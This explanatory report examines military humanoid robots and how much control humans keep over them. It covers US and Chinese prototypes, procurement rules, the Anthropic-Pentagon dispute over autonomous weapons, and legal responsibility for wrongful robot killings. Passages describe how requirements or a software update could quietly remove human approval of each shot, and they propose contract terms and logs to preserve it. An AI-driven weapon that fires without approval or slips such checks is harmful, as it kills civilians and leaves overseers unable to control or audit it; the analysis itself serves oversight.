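The robot performed weakly partly because the Army asked for so much. Robert Griffin of IHMC told Terrill that each requirement alone was beyond current technology. For example, he said no robot can run at 28 miles an hour (45 km/h) with a 50-pound (23 kg) load and keep working for 24 hours. That is about the top speed of a world-class sprinter. His team instead focused on getting Alex to walk unsupported and respond to commands.

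The competition's brief included attack, defence and engaging targets, but neither the Army nor IHMC has confirmed that Alex carries a weapon or can decide to use one. Griffin's view is stricter than Foundation's promise. He said nobody with "a modicum of ethics" would want these robots to make life-or-death decisions, and noted that people can easily confuse or manipulate current AI models. His opinion as a developer would not bind an army that bought the robot.

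Kent describes Alex's control as "hybrid autonomy", a combination of artificial intelligence and human control. According to Centrum.cz, the robot's goals can be set by a human operator, separate planning software or a learned policy. "Hybrid autonomy" can therefore include goals that no person chose. Once it has a goal, Alex assembles its movements from basic actions, which people can edit through a virtual copy of the robot. In the demonstration, a person gave the walking orders and then took over the steering.

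The winning software, from the company Velocity Explorations, could have a larger effect on human control than Alex's legs. It lets a robot listen to radio traffic, work out what people are doing and decide how to act. Soldiers might then not need to give separate orders to a robot that carries ammunition. An armed robot, however, could mistake an overheard remark for an order. If a sergeant told a mortar team to hit a house, the robot might treat this as permission to attack the people inside. A safe design would still require an operator to address the robot directly and choose its target.

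The Humanoid Community of Collaboration will next work on the limits on power and energy, among other things. The competition gave the Army a way to find out what companies can build, but it did not produce a humanoid ready for a unit to use.

### Norinco's humanoid and China's plans

China has shown a humanoid performing a more clearly military task, although viewers can't tell how much of it the robot did by itself. On 3 December, the military channel of state broadcaster CCTV showed a human-sized Norinco robot wearing a helmet and camouflage. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the robot crawled under obstacles on a test ground, picked up a dummy explosive tube, placed the charge and withdrew. It then gestured towards three of the armed forces' four-legged robots, which Chinese media call "robot wolves".

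In another scene, a journalist wore a motion-capture suit and a second humanoid copied her movements in real time. The footage La Nouvelle Tribune describes shows suit control only for this second robot, although the paper treats the whole demonstration as suit-controlled. The first robot may also have had an operator off camera, may have repeated a rehearsed, programmed routine on familiar ground, or may have found the obstacles and placed the charge by itself. A film of the robot alone would look much the same in all three cases.

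Norinco's spokesman, Wang Xiaosen, claims that the robot can patrol autonomously and replace soldiers in dangerous areas, but nobody independent has verified this. Even if it is true, patrolling requires the robot to walk and find its way, not to choose people to attack. Norinco plans to exhibit the robot at the Zhuhai air show from 7 to 13 December. Letting visitors move an obstacle into its path there would be a useful test of whether it can cope without an operator.

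The robot wolves are further along in development than the humanoid, which has appeared only on a test ground. CCTV showed the wolves in July 2025 during an exercise by the Chinese army's 76th Group Army.

There is better evidence of China's intentions than of its robots' abilities. In September, Reuters reviewed more than 100 documents, including military procurement notices, academic studies, patents and defence-company materials. According to TechSpot's summary, Reuters found that China is accelerating research into military humanoids and planning for their eventual use in war. Procurement notices and patents can show what an army wants to buy and what engineers have thought of, but not whether a robot works.

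Other Chinese demonstrations have also relied on human control. The Next Web reports that China showed a motion-controlled humanoid for military tasks at an event for foreign and Chinese cadets in Nanjing. It also reports that the broadcaster France 24 found that viral videos of a Chinese humanoid army were fakes made with artificial intelligence. A convincing video from an unknown source is therefore weak evidence even that a robot exists.

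### Autonomy claimed, demonstrated and confirmed

None of these robots has publicly shown that it can choose a target. Foundation promises human control over that ability but has not yet demonstrated it, and Norinco claims only an ability to patrol. In the table, confirmation means that someone independent of the maker has reported what the robot did and could tell what a person was controlling.

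| Robot | Autonomy claimed | What it demonstrated | Autonomy independently confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom MK-1 in the United States | Turns a goal, such as mapping a building, into its own movements | It walked, withstood pushes and moved blocks, and a reporter drove it with a headset | Keeping its balance, but not handling objects without an operator |
| Phantom MK-1 in Ukraine | A blend of independent operation and supervised remote control | Supply and scouting trials, mostly described by Foundation | None |
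| Alex | A combination of artificial intelligence and human control | It walked on spoken orders and under remote control, but failed to fill a bucket | Walking on spoken orders, in the video that Terrill describes |
| Norinco's humanoid | Patrols by itself | It crawled and placed a dummy charge, while a second robot copied a person in a suit | None |

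## How buying decisions set the degree of autonomy

An army largely decides how autonomous a robot will be when it buys it, often in documents that never mention autonomy. If it asks for a robot that fires within two seconds of detecting an enemy, for example, the operators will rarely have time to approve each shot. In the United States, new offices and deadlines are speeding up purchases of uncrewed weapons, while lawyers, Congress and some software suppliers can slow them down or attach conditions.

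### From research contract to fielded weapon

Military purchases usually begin with a research contract, which pays a company to find out whether an idea works. Foundation's military contracts for the Phantom are research contracts. These contracts seldom settle who decides to shoot, but early engineering choices are expensive to reverse. If only software controls the robot's trigger finger, an army that later wants an electrical lock may have to pay for a new hand or a modified rifle.

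The armed service writes a list of requirements for the weapon. The decision times in *Eyes on the Mission* suggest that a two-second time limit would usually rule out both human approval and a useful veto. A requirement that the robot keep fighting for half an hour without a radio link would rule out both completely. The officer who writes such a requirement may be thinking only about speed or jamming.

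The company then builds a prototype, which the US military often pays for through an "other transaction" agreement that is exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. If the company won the agreement in a competition and completes the prototype successfully, the military can order production models without another competition. The way the prototype divides work between operator and software can therefore carry over into hundreds of robots. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require senior approval of early prototypes, so engineers may settle that division before the reviewing officials see the weapon.

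The test plan determines what the army learns about the robot. If testers count only hits on enemy targets, a mode that fires without approval will probably look better because it is faster. The mode that requires approval may do better if they also count attacks on wrong targets that a supervisor failed to stop. If a robot passed its tests only with an operator approving each shot, the army has no evidence to support letting it fire without approval.

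The legal review and, for most autonomous weapons, the two senior reviews let officials refuse the robot or limit its use, for example by approving a sentry only for shooting at drones. But by the last review the army has spent most of the development money, and refusing a finished robot is much harder than changing one line in a requirement.

After delivery, a software update can add a mode for attacking without approval or shorten the veto window. The directive requires new tests after software changes, but a new senior review only if the changes are substantial. An update is probably the easiest way to remove a person from the loop without anyone outside the programme noticing. Keeping a person in the loop costs least when the buyer writes it into the purchase requirement.

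### Phase III awards

The Small Business Innovation Research programme, which covers one of Foundation's contracts, gives the military another way to buy without a new competition. In Phase I, an agency pays a small company a modest sum to show that an idea is feasible. In Phase II, it pays for further development, usually including a prototype. Phase III covers any later work, including production, that derives from, extends or completes that research, and is funded from outside the programme.

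Companies compete for the earlier awards, and the law treats that competition as sufficient for Phase III. The agency can therefore give the company a contract directly, without having to justify the absence of rival bids. The contract can be of any value, and the company is eligible even if it is no longer a small business. These rules help small inventors keep production work that a larger contractor might otherwise take.

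If the Army wanted 500 Phantoms, it might be able to order them without considering another maker's humanoid, provided the order followed from the earlier research. It would not have to buy any, and the robot would still need the same tests and reviews. But without rival bids, nobody would have to compare the Phantom with a robot that had, say, a separate lock on its trigger, so the Army would have to ask for such a lock if it wanted one.

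### Robots that work without a link

Because enemies can jam radio links, an army choosing between two similar robots will prefer the one that can work without a link. Ukraine's National Guard has used a ground robot that keeps driving when its satellite connection fails, and the US military expects to lose communications in a war in the western Pacific.

But this is better evidence for autonomous driving than for autonomous shooting. Jamming is also a poor argument for putting a human on the loop, because vetoing a shot requires a working link just as much as approving one does.

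### One operator and many robots

The Pentagon wants many uncrewed weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners want "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and an initial ability to operate by 1 October 2027. They also planned to give the armed services instructions by 4 December on career fields for robotics. Those instructions could influence how many machines one person supervises, though Vincent reports no target ratio.

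The more robots each person supervises, the longer a robot may have to wait for approval. In the earlier queue calculation, a supervisor of six robots took an average of 15 seconds to decide on each target, and each robot flagged one every minute. That rate might be realistic for a swarm of drones in battle, but a humanoid searching a house could flag far fewer targets.

If each of the six robots flagged a target only once every ten minutes, the same supervisor would be busy 6% of the time and would decide in about 6.4 seconds on average. Requiring one operator to run many machines therefore doesn't by itself rule out approval of each shot. An army could also have one soldier direct the robots' movements and pass possible targets to whichever trained colleague is free. The pressure to give up that approval is much stronger for large numbers of cheap drones that attack at once than for a few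 humanoids at $150,000 each.

### Faster approvals and fewer testers

Hegseth has also changed how the Pentagon buys these weapons. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported in July that he had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager to oversee the group of programmes for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. One manager can probably settle disputes between programmes faster, but there is no public evidence yet that the post has changed weapons testing.

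*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November that requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". They must also report each case to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's defences against drones. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection.

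He has good reason to hurry, because unauthorised drones have recently flown over American bases in growing numbers. But Vincent doesn't describe a similar record for officials who approve a faulty weapon too quickly. If officials must explain every delay but not every hasty approval, they have a reason to approve.

The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its independent testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Less testing would leave more uncertainty about how often a robot attacks the wrong person. If a robot gets through *n* independent encounters without such an error, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 error-free encounters. If the cut reduced testing in proportion, they would run 1,000, which could show only that the rate was below about three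 in 1,000. In a town where a robot met 10,000 civilians, this would raise the upper limit on the expected number of wrongful attacks from about 10 to about 30.

The cut is only a proposal, however, and the armed services also run their own tests. The November memo applies to counter-drone weapons and leaves legal reviews in place. Haste can even favour a human in the loop. A weapon whose operator selects every target doesn't need senior review, so a programme manager with a tight deadline might keep the operator's approval to avoid two rounds of paperwork. The Pentagon would weaken this incentive if it often waived the reviews. Faster buying is therefore more likely to produce badly tested robots than to shift every robot's operator from "in" to "on" the loop.

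### Fear that an adversary will go first

Hegseth took the name of the project to set up the new command from the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, where an outnumbered English army with longbows defeated the French. He argued that cheap, mass-produced drones and robots could similarly defeat expensive older weapons. Vincent points out that France eventually won the war.

The fear of falling behind has some basis. Reuters found evidence in Chinese procurement notices and patents that China is planning for military humanoids, and Foundation uses competition with China to promote the Phantom. But no army has publicly shown a humanoid that chooses its own targets, so no army is visibly ahead. Ukraine has more urgent reasons than the United States to remove the operator, but it still relies mainly on remote control.

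The Agincourt comparison supports buying many cheap robots, but not letting them fire without approval. A country would gain nothing by being first to field a humanoid that confused its own soldiers with the enemy's. The fear of falling behind is still hard to dispel, because each side mostly sees the other's demonstrations and documents and may suspect that the real programme is secret.

### Commanders, lawyers and Congress

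Commanders have their own reasons to keep control of armed robots. An officer who sends soldiers into a building behind a robot needs to know where it will point its rifle. After Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement. It is unknown how many officers would refuse an armed humanoid today, and their distrust might fade after a few months without an accident.

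Legal review is a firmer obstacle because the weapon can't enter service without it. Even the counter-drone memo requires officials to send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel. The first version also included a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel, which the corrected copy dropped. The only explanation, in a footnote, is that the correction removes references to that lawyer's post, so the change may have been clerical. Legal reviewers can also approve a weapon under limited conditions, which commanders then have to enforce.

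Congress can limit the Pentagon's money and powers, but it does not consistently slow the Pentagon down. The new command needs legislation to become a full combatant command, and the Senate's draft defense bill would require operators to be able to stop an autonomous weapon's attack. But the command's planners wrote that, without legislation, the defense secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary". In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) finds that both chambers' bills try to check the Pentagon's power over policy while making it easier to buy new technology.

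Suppliers can also set limits, as Foundation does by promising human control over lethal force. The biggest test of such limits so far involved a software company.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Phantom uses a language model to turn instructions into movements, so a model supplier's terms of use could affect what an armed humanoid may do. Anthropic's large language model, Claude, is not known to control any armed robot.

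American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for artificial intelligence services.

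The word "lawful" is less restrictive than it sounds, because US policy permits weapons that select and attack people once they have passed the required reviews, and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy. Anthropic asked for a stricter limit than the government had set for itself.

Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's position on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called the partially autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses vital to the defence of democracy, and accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which take people "out of the loop entirely", might prove critical too. He objected that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. He said that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability.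 He added that, as far as the company knew, its two limits had not held back military use of Claude.

The Pentagon's main argument was about who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The government also argued in court that the restrictions could leave commanders unsure how they could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with President Trump, similarly objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* to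 a vital supplier reserving control over lawful military uses.

The Pentagon has a strong point about accountability, since voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company. Having to telephone a supplier during a battle would also be absurd. But accountability is a weaker argument for punishing the company, because the Pentagon could have bought another model, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. On reliability, Amodei's public statement contained no test results, so readers had to trust his judgment.

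At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The government had previously reserved the supply-chain label for threats such as foreign sabotage. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company.

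The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the wording of a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and Washington.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the two courts reached opposite results. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the first designation, and on 27 August she ruled fully against it. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond and had broken the law on supply-chain risks. That law covers only the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a Claude model after delivery, and the government conceded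 that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind it refers to "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The majority held that the law didn't require hostile intent, and that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations even if the company couldn't alter the model afterwards. It also found that the designation resulted from the failed contract talks, not from Anthropic's public criticism.

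The courts also weighed the same events differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals judges relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on a claim that Anthropic had said a planned operation would break its terms. Lin noted that the researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had fixed the problem. She also found that an unnamed executive had commented to a software vendor about what appears to be the same operation, and that Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection.

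The appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's judgment was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. It therefore did not find that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Neither court had to settle the original disagreement, which was whether Claude was reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

The second designation was still in force in November 2026, according to the latest reports. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, which asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk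 Designation Upheld*, calls such requests a long shot in general but thinks this one has a better chance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in Lin's account of the negotiations, and Michael may have been describing older terms. His position also matters for armed robots more generally, because Directive 3000.09 requires whoever holds it to approve most autonomous weapons before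 formal development.

The dispute suggests that a supplier's terms are a fairly weak way to keep a person in control. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its limits. The Pentagon could also switch to another supplier.

OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also prohibit using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI similar to the one it refused from another company. But it is unclear what "direct" covers, because a model might identify targets for a weapon without directing it.

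### What a contract could require

An army could avoid the argument about private vetoes by writing the limits into its own contract. The army would then set the rules, and the supplier would have to build a robot that followed them. The table gives four contract terms for an armed humanoid, with illustrative figures.

| Subject | What the contract could require | How the army could check |
|---|---|---|
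| Silence | The weapon stays locked until an operator approves an attack on a particular target, and the software has no other firing mode | Show the robot valid targets for a day while the operator does nothing |
| Lost link | The weapon locks within two seconds, and any unused approval expires | Jam the link at random moments, including just after an approval |
| Logs | The robot records its camera images, the software's labels, the state of the link and every command, with times | Stage a shooting and ask investigators to reconstruct it from the log alone |
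| Updates | No new software may control the weapon until the army has tested and reviewed it | Try to install an unapproved version |

The contract's term on silence has to define "a particular target", or a supplier could count "anyone inside with a gun" as a particular target. The army should own the log and be able to read it without the supplier's help. The log would record who approved a shot and how long the operator took to decide. The contract could also limit how many robots one operator may supervise, based on tests with real operators.

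The Pentagon already does something similar to the contract term on updates. According to Lin's order, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, because a new model completely replaces the old one. A humanoid would also need physical tests. Repeating the full review for every small repair would be slow, so the contract could allow quick fixes to unarmed functions but keep the weapon locked until testing is complete.

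These terms would not stop an army that changed its mind, because a buyer can waive conditions it wrote itself. The army's engineers might also be able to add a new firing mode. Field reports that both chambers' bills would make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights generally let the government modify technology for its own use and share it with other contractors. The army would no longer depend on one supplier for repairs, but it could also more easily remove a safeguard without that supplier's help. The contract could at least require a named official to sign any change to the firing rules and the robot's log to record when the change took effect.

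## Who is responsible for an unlawful killing

When an army's robot unlawfully kills a civilian, the state that used it is responsible, even if the robot acted autonomously. It is harder to say which person, if any, deserves punishment. Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does, a problem they call the responsibility gap.

Suppose a humanoid robot enters a house ahead of a squad of soldiers. In the kitchen, a plumber is kneeling by the sink with a cordless drill, whose grip and barrel look much like a pistol's. The robot's software labels him as armed, and the robot shoots him dead. Anyone who looked carefully at the video would have recognised the drill.

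A soldier who checks his target as the law requires and still makes an honest mistake has usually broken no law. Investigators therefore have to find out what people knew and could have checked, as well as what the robot did.

### The case for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between actions. An ordinary machine's manual describes how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses it as described takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

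A machine that learns while it works upsets this division of responsibility. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records what each stretch of ground looked like and how hard it was to cross, then uses those records to judge new ground. The rover drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to, the programmer's method was sound, and the rover acted partly on experience it had gained on Mars. Matthias concludes that blaming either person would be unjust. But he thinks society can't do without learning machines, so it has to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

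Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a stricter conclusion about war. His example is an aircraft whose artificial intelligence deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. His argument has five steps:

1. A war is just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers can't answer for an autonomous weapon's choices, because they neither predicted nor controlled them.
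3. The commander can't answer for them either, because his orders influence the weapon without determining what it does.
4. The machine can't answer for them, because nobody can punish a thing that doesn't suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

The robot in the kitchen is a weaker example than Sparrow's aircraft. His argument concerns machines that act for reasons and revise their own beliefs, and he accepts that existing autonomous weapons are more like artillery that may land off target. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, stress that the argument covers only the few robots sophisticated enough to choose their own goals but not sophisticated enough to feel pain. A humanoid that mistakes a drill for a pistol has erred while pursuing a goal that people gave it.

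Matthias's version is closer to the plumber's case, especially if the robot keeps learning after it leaves the factory. An army could largely prevent such learning by freezing the software between tested updates, but even a frozen network can make unexpected mistakes in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Objections to the argument

The claim that someone must answer for the deaths is open to doubt because some deaths are nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, give the example of a bridge that collapses after rain that comes once in 300 years. Nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make the bridge stronger could do more good elsewhere. They argue that engineers and regulators should likewise decide how reliable an armed robot must be, and that the main moral question is whether the risk is distributed fairly.

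Sparrow allows for accidents too. His objection is narrower and more defensible: he opposes weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. The comparison with a bridge also depends on someone having set a standard that others can check. Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum error rate, so the plumber's family could not find out whether his death was a rare accident or whether the robot should never have entered service. They would also have borne the risk without choosing it.

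Programmers are easier to blame than Sparrow's argument suggests, since he accepts that they are responsible if they were negligent. An engineer who never tested the robot on people holding tools could hardly claim that the plumber's death was unforeseeable.

One of Matthias's own examples supports this point. He describes software that looks for cancer cells in lung samples, whose designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. He thinks they did the best they could. Someone must similarly choose how confident a weapon's software must be before it labels a man as armed. A low setting protects the soldiers but kills more people holding drills, while a high one does the reverse. The person who chooses the setting can't foresee the plumber's death, but influences how often such deaths happen.

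Matthias would reply that a statistic can't rule out a particular error by a machine, and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. But people are often held responsible for taking risks without knowing whom they will harm, as when a driver overtakes on a blind bend.

The claim about commanders has attracted the most replies. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who make their own choices but can't be held fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. They add that it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. An officer who sends a robot into a family's house, knowing that it is bad at recognising tools, is negligent in much the same way. But he would have a good defence if every test had shown that the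 robot recognised tools reliably.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, places responsibility across the whole military chain of command. This is realistic, because many people contribute to a decision to use a weapon. The danger is that each person's share of the blame is so small that nobody receives more than a reprimand.

Champagne and Tonkens suggest that before an army uses autonomous robots, a senior commander or president should publicly agree to take the blame for whatever the robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility and compare it with that of a ship's captain, who answers for the crew's conduct as part of the job. If nobody agreed, the army would not use the robots. Champagne and Tonkens don't endorse using such weapons, but think a volunteer would remove Sparrow's objection.

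Their proposal would give a commander a strong reason to demand good tests, and the plumber's family would know who had accepted responsibility. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty. If a general had checked everything he reasonably could, it would be unjust to imprison him for the plumber's death, even if he had signed the form. He could fairly lose his post or his rank, a consequence people in high office already accept for failures they did not cause.

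The claim that nobody can punish a machine is the strongest part of the argument. Courts punish companies, which don't suffer either, but Champagne and Tonkens answer that a fine works because it hurts the people who own or run the company, and that no part of a robot can suffer this way. Sparrow adds that a robot capable of real suffering would deserve the same concern as a soldier, so there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

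Even if all these claims were true, an army could avoid the problem by requiring a person to approve each shot. Sparrow agrees that this would work in the short to medium term, but he expects armies to abandon the requirement eventually because battles will become too fast and radio links are easy to attack. Even with the requirement in place, he thinks it would be unclear how much to blame a pilot who destroys an aircraft that software has wrongly marked as hostile. Patriot crews faced a similar problem in 2003, when their screens showed friendly aircraft as missiles.

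### What the law requires

Prosecutors generally have to prove an operator's state of mind to convict him of a war crime. The International Criminal Court can convict a person of attacking civilians only if he did so intentionally, and an honest belief that the victim held a pistol would normally defeat that charge. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway. An army can punish mere carelessness under its own law. American military law, for example, includes the offences of negligent homicide and dereliction of duty.

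A commander may be guilty for his own decision, such as ordering soldiers to shoot everyone in a house. He may also be guilty through command responsibility, which covers crimes he did not order. Prosecutors must then show that he had effective control over the people who committed the crime, that he knew or should have known about it, and that he failed to prevent or punish it.

It is doubtful whether command responsibility applies to robots at all. Human Rights Watch (2015), quoted in International Business Times' *Killer robots*, concludes that fully autonomous weapons might trigger the doctrine because they are similar to soldiers in some legal respects, but that commanders would still escape liability in most cases. More fundamentally, the doctrine depends on a subordinate's crime, and a robot can't commit one because it has no criminal intent. Just Security finds it unclear whether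 or how a court could apply the doctrine even to the commander who approved the original targets for the drone swarm that hunts a scattered tank formation.

A commander's own decision to send the robot is a better basis for a charge, because a court would not have to decide whether the robot committed a crime. A gunner who shells a village is responsible for firing the gun, and a court could likewise ask what the commander knew about the robot when he sent it into a house where people lived.

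The plumber's family might sue the manufacturer instead. In an ordinary product-liability case, they would have to show that a defect in the robot's design, manufacture or warnings caused his death. *Killer Robots and the Laws of Man*, an opinion article in the Budapest Business Journal, warns that this would be hard to prove for such advanced technology. A warning to the army that the robot sometimes mistakes tools for guns could also protect the company, although the plumber never saw it.

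American law gives military suppliers further protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine pilot had drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outward. The Supreme Court ruled that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. If the US Army had specified a ten-second veto window, the maker of the humanoid might therefore escape liability for it. The contract would be evidence that the army had chosen the window.

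After a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, families of the people killed sued the United States and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because the law bars suits over the armed forces' combat activities in wartime. American courts have disagreed about how far this protection extends to contractors.

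A no-fault scheme could compensate the plumber's family without a finding that anyone had done wrong. Human Rights Watch objects that this would not express a moral judgment or deter future killings. The scheme could still pay for his funeral and support his children, and it would not prevent a separate criminal investigation.

The state's responsibility is the simplest to establish. Under international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, even when soldiers disobey orders, and nobody has to identify the guilty person first. The "legal vacuum" that The Independent (Uganda) describes around killings by humanoids is an exaggeration. Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, acknowledges that it would be relatively easy to assign responsibility to the state that used one.

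Enforcing that responsibility is harder. Foreign courts generally grant states immunity for what their forces do in war, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran took the United States to that court over the destruction of Flight 655. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. Such a payment recognises the families' loss, but they don't learn from it which person did wrong. Human Rights Watch argues that punishing individuals matters because it shows families who was responsible and avoids blaming a whole nation.

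### The plumber's death under four kinds of control

The robot does the same thing to the plumber in each row of this table, but prosecutors would start with different people.

| Type of control | Whom could prosecutors charge? | What would they have to prove? | Which records would they need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The operator | He recognised the drill, or saw a serious risk that the man was a civilian, and fired anyway | The video he saw, his commands, the robot's movements and the delay on the link |
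| Approval of each shot | The operator, and any officer who pressed him to approve | He recognised the drill or knowingly approved without checking, or the officer knew that operators were not checking | The image and label on his screen, the time he took, his earlier decisions and his orders |
| Supervision with a ten-second veto | The commander who organised the supervision, or the supervisor if he could have stopped the shot | The commander knew that supervisors would miss wrong targets, or the supervisor recognised the drill in time and let the robot fire | The time of the alert, everything else on the screen, the number of robots and the results of exercises |
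| No supervision | The commander who sent the robot, and perhaps officials who approved it | They knew of a serious risk that it would shoot civilians and used it anyway | Test results, approval documents, mission orders and the software version |

For a serious charge based on intent or recklessness, prosecutors would need to show that someone had that state of mind. An army's own law might punish the same person for carelessness.

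Teleoperation is closest to a soldier firing a rifle. The operator saw the plumber and moved the robot's finger, so his defence would depend mainly on what the picture showed. But the robot might also have fired without his command. If it stumbled on a bag of tools, its software might have tightened the hand to keep hold of the gun and pulled the trigger. Investigators would have to compare the operator's commands with the robot's joint movements to establish whether he had fired.

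When the operator must approve each shot, the log might record that he accepted the "armed" label after 1.2 seconds, as he had accepted the previous 40. Prosecutors could present this as evidence that he was no longer checking. His lawyer could use the same log to argue that he had more cases than anyone could check, and that automation bias was a predictable result. An order telling operators to approve faster would strengthen the defence and implicate the officer who wrote it.

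If the supervisor had ten seconds to veto the shot and did nothing, his failure to act is a crime only if he had a duty to act and was able to. His orders to watch the robot would normally establish the duty. Whether he was able to act depends on how much time he had. Suppose the alert appeared at 14:02:10 and the robot fired at 14:02:20, but the supervisor was judging another robot's target until 14:02:17. He then had three seconds, less than people typically needed for even a simple decision in *Eyes on the Mission*, so convicting him would be unjust. If he instead opened the picture immediately, enlarged the drill and let the countdown run out, he would be about as guilty as an operator who had approved the shot.

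In the first of those situations, the most important evidence would date from before the killing. Suppose an exercise had shown that the robot wrongly labelled one resident in 100 as armed, and that supervisors missed half of those errors. A commander who read this result and then sent the robots into houses with 400 residents should have expected them to shoot about two unarmed people. He could not claim that such a death was a surprise, even though he could not have known which residents would be shot.

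He might answer that soldiers also shoot people holding tools, especially when they are frightened. If he could show that soldiers did so more often than supervised robots, he would have a serious defence, because his decision might have saved civilian lives. That defence would be weaker if he could have required the operator to approve each shot with few drawbacks, since that might also have saved the plumber.

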